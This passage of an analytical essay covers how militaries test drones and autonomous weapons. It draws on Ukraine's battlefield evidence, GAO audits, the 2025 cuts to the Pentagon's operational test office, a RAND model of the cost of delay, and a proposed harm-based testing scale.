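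Mistakes are even harder to find. Video can show that a drone hit a man without showing who he was. If jamming cuts the link before impact, there may be no video. A unit that hits its own side has no reason to submit the recording for points, and may not know what it hit. If one in 1,000 of the strikes recorded in 2025 was a mistake of this kind, there were about 820, and the points system could have credited many as successes. Ukraine could learn more by rewarding units that report mistakes and having a separate team compare a random sample of recordings with intelligence about who was there.

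Hundreds of companies make small attack drones or their parts, so one software fault is unlikely to disable the whole arsenal. But this variety also means there is less evidence about each product. Half a million deliveries divided among 1,100 products average about 450 each. Even if soldiers used each item once and reported every result accurately, 450 uses without a failure would rule out only failure rates higher than about 1 in 150.

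Secrecy prevents other buyers from seeing most of what Ukraine learns. The Kyiv Independent describes Anduril promoting its "success in Ukraine" while pitching new drones that were winning Pentagon contracts. Combat use is a reason to look at a product, but a buyer should ask how many drones the company sent, which version they were, and how many returned or hit their targets.

### Lessons for another war

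Ukraine's experience is most useful to an army that expects to fight Russia soon on similar ground. Jacoby questions how much of Ukraine's model NATO countries can adopt, because a few giant companies dominate their arms industries, only their defence ministries buy weapons, and most of their soldiers know little about drones. Ukraine's units have technicians who can repair a mediocre drone, but the same drone might be useless to a unit without such technicians.

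The front is also an unusual place to test target recognition. Drones have turned it into a "kill zone" about 20 miles wide, where few vehicles move without a military purpose. Software that treats every moving vehicle as hostile might do fairly well there but kill many civilians in a crowded city. A drone that works over Ukrainian fields may also lack the range for the Pacific, and combat in Ukraine can't test it over warm, salty water.

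Some findings should carry over better. A radio link that fails under moderate jamming in Ukraine will probably fail elsewhere, and a launcher that sticks is a problem anywhere. Armies can also use the enemy's methods in their own tests. If soldiers record the signals that defeated a drone, engineers in another country can replay them on a test range, much as inverter manufacturers replayed the Blue Cut fault.

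### Who can plead necessity

Ukraine has good reasons to accept weapons that a peacetime army would reject. Russia has more artillery, and Kyiv hopes drones can make up for that and for a shortage of soldiers, according to OSW (2025). A drone that fails half the time can still save an infantryman from attacking a trench. And if the design changes every three months, a three-month approval process may certify one the enemy already knows how to defeat.

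This argument is convincing for a weapon that usually fails by missing. It is weaker for one that may attack the wrong people, because its failures can cause casualties as well as waste drones. A commander might still accept the argument where soldiers would otherwise die and civilians have left. But necessity does not justify skipping a quick test, such as an afternoon on the range with a second vehicle.

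An army at peace has a weaker case for the exemption. Keeping a drone in trials for another month does not kill its soldiers now, though they may die later if it enters a war with the wrong drones, and Grynkewich has warned that NATO will face the conditions seen in Ukraine. That is a reason to fund better jammers, opposing forces and frequent exercises now, while failures do little harm. Germany's plans for the HX-2 and a rival drone partly follow this logic. Defence24 describes contracts worth up to €300 million each, with strict performance targets and a first purchase in the mid-four-digit range rather than an immediate mass order.

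Foreign vendors use the war to test their products without sharing Ukraine's danger, and those that only want a combat record for marketing don't share its urgency either. Ukraine can still choose to accept this arrangement, which gives it access to weapons and software it might not otherwise get. The arrangement is fairer if the product has already passed a range trial under current jamming, few soldiers depend on it at first, and the company has engineers nearby to repair it. Vyskub wants Western companies to keep permanent staff in Ukraine for much the same reason.

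## Audits and models: what testing costs and what cutting it costs

A month of trials takes up a peacetime army's money, range time and engineers' attention. In wartime, soldiers may also die because of the delay. Auditors and policy researchers have tried to compare these losses with the consequences of leaving faults in place, and they have much better figures for the money than for the lives.

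### What a test programme costs

Operational tests account for a small share of the cost of most large weapons. Michael Gilmore, who directed the Pentagon's operational test office from 2009 to 2017, estimated them at about 1% or less of a typical programme's acquisition cost. He had an interest in giving a low figure, and his estimate excludes the developmental tests that come earlier.

The share rises as the order shrinks, because the number of trials needed doesn't depend on how many machines the army buys. The drones in the first Gauntlet cost about $5,000 each. Three hundred flights without an attack on the wrong target would rule out an error rate above about 1%. If every flight destroyed a drone, the drones alone would cost $1.5 million:

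| Drones ordered | Price of the order | Test flights as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | $70 million | 2% |
| 2,400 | $12 million | 13% |
| 500 | $2.5 million | 60% |

Neros won orders of the first two sizes. A start-up that hoped to sell 500 drones could not afford the flights, so a rule that made every company pay for its own tests would favour large firms. The army could pay instead. It could also have the drones break off each attack just before impact, so that most of them survive.

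Test staff and equipment are scarce too. According to *Weapon Systems Testing*, a December 2025 audit by the Government Accountability Office, testers depend on individual weapons programmes to pay for new digital tools, and programmes with small budgets may struggle to afford them. The armed forces also have trouble matching private salaries for people with the right skills. Air Force testers told the auditors that getting models and data from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

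The harm done by withholding a useful machine is harder to record. Nobody keeps a list of the soldiers who died because a drone was still in trials. Some cases are known, such as the two Taiwanese F-16 pilots who died after fainting while their air force waited for a ground-collision system that might have saved them.

### Whether tests cause the delays

Major American weapons take so long to develop that final testing can account for only a small part of the time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) puts the average time to deliver a capability at more than 12 years, up from about 10 in 2019. Cutting three months of testing would shorten a 12-year programme by about 2%.

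Programme managers often tell auditors that problems found in testing delayed their programmes. GAO, which calls testing the "canary in the coal mine", thinks the trouble usually starts earlier, when officials justify a programme by assuming that the weapon will do well in its tests. Testers then find faults that engineers have to fix late, which takes longer and costs more.

GAO's figures on fast-track programmes support this view. The *middle tier of acquisition* is a purchasing route meant to produce a working prototype or a fielded weapon within five years. Of 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025, GAO found that 18 began with immature technology. Faster testing won't keep a programme on schedule if its sensor doesn't work yet.

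In November 2025, the Pentagon and the Navy complained that a draft of GAO's audit unfairly blamed testing for delays, and GAO clarified the text. That month, Hegseth ordered the department to reduce test oversight as part of a plan to get weapons to troops sooner.

Testers cause some delay. Air Force officials told GAO that testers had historically withheld their findings until someone signed the final report, so engineers lost time they could have spent on repairs. But Gilmore's staff reviewed delayed programmes and found that faults revealed by tests had caused delays much more often than problems with running the tests.

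This evidence comes mostly from documents and interviews, often with people who have something to defend. A better study would compare similar programmes that had different amounts of testing. That would be difficult because the most heavily tested programmes are probably also the most complicated.

### Testing earlier and more often

GAO's remedy is to spread testing through the whole of development. In the 2025 audit, it compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices that it had observed at leading companies:

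- involve testers when planning the purchase;
- test repeatedly while the design can still change;
- give testers *digital twins*, which are virtual copies of a product, and *digital threads*, which link the data from its design, manufacture and use;
- keep asking users what they need.

The policies included parts of this advice for software and urgent purchases, but mostly left it out for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most of the spending. GAO also examined eight programmes and found no evidence that any had followed the practices. Officials from nearly half the programmes said they had not consulted testers when planning the purchase.

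Some testers already use digital tools well. The Army's test command has built digital models of its vehicle ranges, which let it run far more trials than it could on the ground and simulate weather the real range doesn't have that day. It still needs real drives to check the models, just as the Air Force needed real flights to check its simulated dogfights.

GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon accepted seven and partly accepted five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which would have required agreements with users on how they would give regular feedback during testing. Members of the congressional armed services committees wrote in a letter to Hegseth, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), that the department had addressed none of the 13 by 12 August.

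The Pentagon had reasonably asked GAO to estimate what the changes would cost and save, but GAO did not. The audit shows that the policies differ from what successful companies do, but not that copying those companies would help weapons programmes finish sooner. The companies may have succeeded for other reasons, and they don't have an enemy trying to defeat their products.

The advice is still plausible, since soldiers tried Patriot too late to change its basic design. Continuous testing also matches much of what the Pentagon's leadership wants, because engineers get results in weeks and can revise the machine quickly. But it needs testers from the first year of a programme, and an office that has just lost most of its staff will find it harder to supply them.

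### A model of the cost of waiting

The best-known estimate of the harm caused by caution comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report on driverless cars by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It compared releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

Because nobody knew how quickly self-driving cars would improve, how fast people would adopt them or how much safer human driving would become, Kalra and Groves ran their model with many combinations of assumptions. In nearly all of them, early release saved more lives than waiting over the first years, and over several decades it always saved at least as many. In some combinations, waiting led to more than half a million additional American deaths.

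A simplified version shows why the numbers get so large. Suppose human drivers kill 40,000 people a year and driverless cars take on half of all driving. Cars that are 10% safer save 2,000 lives a year, and cars that are 90% safer save 18,000. If the cars improve steadily from 10% to 90% safer over ten years, releasing them at the start saves about 100,000 lives in that time. Keeping them in testing for those ten years saves nobody, and people only start buying them afterward.

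The conclusion depends on the cars being 10% safer on the day of release. If they were 10% more dangerous, they would kill an extra 2,000 people a year until somebody noticed. Showing a 10% improvement from deaths alone would take at least four times the 11 billion miles that Kalra's earlier paper gave for 20%. A regulator applying the 10% rule would have had to judge the cars by less serious crashes and hope that deaths followed the same pattern.

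Driverless cars have spread much more slowly than the model's more optimistic scenarios assumed. In 2017, some people expected them to go on sale by 2020, but Waymo still runs its cars as taxis. Its fleet drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year. At the national death rate, about two people a year would die if humans drove the distance Waymo's cars cover, so few lives are at stake so far.

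This slow start owes more to hard engineering and expensive cars than to demands for near-perfection, since no federal regulator has to approve driving software. Waymo's cars now have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and they would pass the stricter 75% test if deaths fell by as much. But an early release can delay the benefits if it destroys public trust, as Cruise's did.

### Applying the model to weapons

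The same reasoning can work for weapons if we put in the right quantities. Suppose that in wartime a new drone would save *s* soldiers a month, and that a test delays it by *m* months. The test has a probability *q* of getting the army to fix a fault that would otherwise kill *k* people. If the war has already begun, the test saves more lives than it costs when:

*qk* > *sm*

Say the drone saves ten soldiers a month, and the test has a 10% chance of removing a fault that would kill 20 people. For an army at peace, assume a 2% chance of war each year and that the drone stays in service for ten years.

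| Situation | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths the test prevents |
|---|---|---|
| War, one-month test | 10 | 2 |
| War, one-day test that is just as likely to find the fault | 0.3 | 2 |
| Peace, one-month test | 0.02 | 0.4 |

The army at war should do a day of trials but skip the month-long ones. The army at peace should do the whole month, because war is unlikely to begin during that month, while an uncorrected fault stays in the drone for years. These results are consistent with the view that Ukraine can reasonably claim an exemption and that an army at peace has a weaker claim to one.

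But nobody knows the true values for a real drone, and an official who wants to field it can always choose a high *s* and a low *k*. RAND had good records of how many people human drivers kill, but armies have much poorer records of how often soldiers attack the wrong people, so they often cannot say what "10% better than a human" would mean.

The formula also gives a soldier and a villager equal weight, regardless of who takes the risk. People on the road can benefit from safer cars as well as suffer from their faults, but the villager under the drone may get none of the benefit of early fielding. Machines also don't improve in storage. RAND's early cars kept improving because people drove them, but a drone stored through five years of peace will still have the same faults, and by then the enemy may have found a way to exploit them.

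The model is most convincing for defensive weapons such as Patriot, which can save many lives and usually threaten few bystanders, and least convincing for weapons that choose targets among civilians. Testing either kind prevents deaths only if the army acts on the results, which it failed to do with Patriot's identification equipment.

### The cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles failed in combat in Vietnam and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun performed badly. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by POGO, a group that campaigns for stronger government oversight, describes the office's rules. Manufacturers may not take part in operational tests of their own weapons. For weapons on the office's list, the Pentagon may build only a small first batch, often 10% of the total, until Congress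 has the office's report. The office cannot veto a weapon, however, and the Defense Secretary may order full production despite a bad report.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support. He wrote that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that kept the department from deploying weapons quickly, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*. He expected to save $300 million a year, which is more than $3 million for each post removed, so most of the saving would have to come from contracts and other spending. In August 2026 members of Congress were still asking for the analysis behind the figure.

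The Pentagon expects to spend $2.4 trillion on its costliest weapons. If it spent that over 20 years, the $300 million a year saved by cutting testing would be a quarter of 1% of the total. Repairing one serious fault discovered after a large fleet has entered service could cost more than a year of those savings.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the cuts published in June, gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each area:

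| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total listed | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May total is 89 rather than 126, probably because the table omits two directorates that the office closed. One of them covered emerging technologies, according to Military Times (2026). Cyber has recovered nearly all its posts and land hardly any.

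The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell. It ranged from 237 to 266 between the 2021 and 2024 fiscal years, and was 173 in 2025. POGO reports a drop from 251 in May 2025 to 152 in August, but it counts only programmes listed for operational testing. GAO also counts those listed only for live-fire testing, in which testers fire real munitions to see how well a weapon destroys targets or survives hits. Breaking Defense describes 173 as the number before the removals, but GAO's table gives it as the number afterwards.

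The office removed some programmes from its list because they had finished testing, others because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and the rest because it decided they no longer needed its attention. Even with the shorter list, there were 3.8 programmes for each authorised post by January 2026, up from 2.1 before the cuts.

The Army's new XM7 rifle is one of the programmes that lost operational-test oversight. In its latest annual report, the operational-test office had written that the rifle and its computerised sight were unlikely to complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. The Army can still run its own tests, but it would then be judging a rifle it wants, an arrangement Congress tried to end in 1983.

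### What the auditors found

The office independently scrutinises few fast-track weapons. In February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 fast-track, or middle-tier, efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. The law does not explicitly put these efforts under the office. The office's *action officers*, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that the armed services might use the fast-track route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Some of the other 95 or so efforts are still prototypes, and the services run their own tests, so these efforts are not all untested weapons in soldiers' hands.

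Action officers also said they now had more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. Military Times reports gaps in expertise on electronic warfare, which matter because jamming defeated many Western weapons in Ukraine. When the contractor support stopped, officers also lost access to test data for about two months, because a contractor managed the database.

GAO did find that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's work. Most of its evidence of harm comes from interviews with staff who have reason to dislike the cuts, but the numbers of posts and programmes support their account of a heavier workload.

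Hegseth openly accepted this trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That makes sense when acquisition risk means losing money on a drone that never works, but less sense when testers miss a fault, because soldiers then encounter it in operations.

Two former directors of the office go further and argue that cutting tests can slow the use of new weapons. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) write that commanders hesitate to rely on a machine whose limits they don't know. They concede that large tests of many systems together are complex, costly and slow. Neither man is a neutral judge of his old office, but the Air Force's decision to stop Patriot batteries from firing in 2003 supports their argument.

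### Why the effects are hard to see

Nobody can yet attribute a rise in field failures to the cuts. Military Times notes that GAO identified a risk but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with an undetected fault. The cuts may be harmless, but a year and a half without a known failure is very weak evidence that they are.

Researchers can treat a sudden change of this size as a *natural experiment* and compare results before and after it. The comparison is difficult here because weapons that skipped a test in 2025 may not see combat for years, and Hegseth changed the purchasing rules during the same period. Serious faults are also rare. If the forces normally discovered five a year in weapons already in service, and the cuts raised that to six, researchers would need about 33 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

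The cuts also make faults harder to count, because the testing office that lost its staff was one of the main places that recorded them. With fewer people looking for faults, the official count could fall even as weapons got worse. According to Senator Warren's office, by 31 July 2026 the testing office's website no longer carried any of its unclassified annual reports. The testing office had also missed a deadline to tell Congress how the reorganisation had affected testing.

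To learn more quickly whether the cuts matter, an independent team could randomly pick ten of the programmes the office dropped and give them the operational tests they would have had. If the team found no serious faults that the services had missed, Hegseth would have much better evidence for his claim of redundancy, and if it found several, the Pentagon could fix them before a war.

### Ten AI projects

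GAO's October 2026 review of military AI has a similar weakness, because the auditors asked ten officials about their projects rather than testing the projects themselves. KJZZ describes the projects as including tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. Because the sample was so small, even a random choice of projects would have left wide margins of error:

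| Answer | Officials out of ten | 95% interval for a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 | 26% to 88% |
| Requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets | 4 | 12% to 74% |
| Did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment | 3 | 7% to 65% |

GAO selected the projects, so even these intervals understate the uncertainty about the other 300 or so. The first answer is also ambiguous, because finding risks is part of a tester's job and the six teams that had found some may have been more careful than the other four.

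The tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is not a formal department instruction, so it has less force than Directive 3000.09. Most of the officials said they had taken at least initial steps to follow it. They wanted more access to people who understood the guidance, but the division that could help was short-staffed. Its officials told GAO they were unlikely to hire while their office was restructuring, according to Military Times.

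ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* (2026) also mentions that people in the department interpret the guidance differently. A regular meeting could settle many of these disagreements with little effort. The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council that holds those meetings and to address the vacancies, but had done neither by 22 October.

### Cheaper ways to test

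The Pentagon could save money without losing much safety by matching the tests to the harm a machine can do. It already has different purchasing routes for different kinds of programme, and GAO describes the routes as designed around each weapon's characteristics and risks. But the law requires the operational test office to oversee programmes mainly because they are large or expensive. A $5,000 drone can kill the wrong family as easily as a $5 million one. A scale based on harm might look like this:

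| Machine | Plausible serious failure | Evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed scout drone | Soldiers lose the drone | The maker's tests and a short trial by soldiers |
| Attack drone steered by an operator | It explodes near its crew | The same, plus independent tests of the fuse and the abort command |
| Drone that flies itself to a chosen vehicle | It hits the vehicle next to it | The same, plus 300 attacks with other vehicles nearby |
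| Drone that picks its own targets near civilians | It attacks people no one chose | The same, plus thousands of checked simulations, limits on place and time, and independent review |

With the scale, testers would not have to test machines that mostly endanger themselves. Companies would have a reason to describe their drones as less autonomous than they are, so someone independent would have to assign each drone's category. A drone should also move up the scale if a software update lets it choose its own targets.

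Sharing test results would save more. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon should have its own digital store of them, instead of relying on a contractor's. If one team has recorded the jamming signals that defeated a drone, other companies shouldn't have to pay to rediscover them. Small firms would gain most, because they can't afford their own test ranges. The Pentagon would have to protect the store from enemy hackers and keep some test cases secret from the companies, which might otherwise build drones that pass the known tests but fail others.

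Limited early release can supply evidence that no test range can. Schmidt and Guertin propose that front-line units try prototypes alongside proven weapons, as long as the trial is "controlled and reversible". But removing faulty software does not reverse a strike on the wrong house. A self-targeting drone should therefore be released first where civilians have left and an older weapon is ready to take over, and the limits should widen only after someone outside the programme has examined the results. It is not clear who would do this for the roughly 95 fast-track efforts missing from the operational test office's list.
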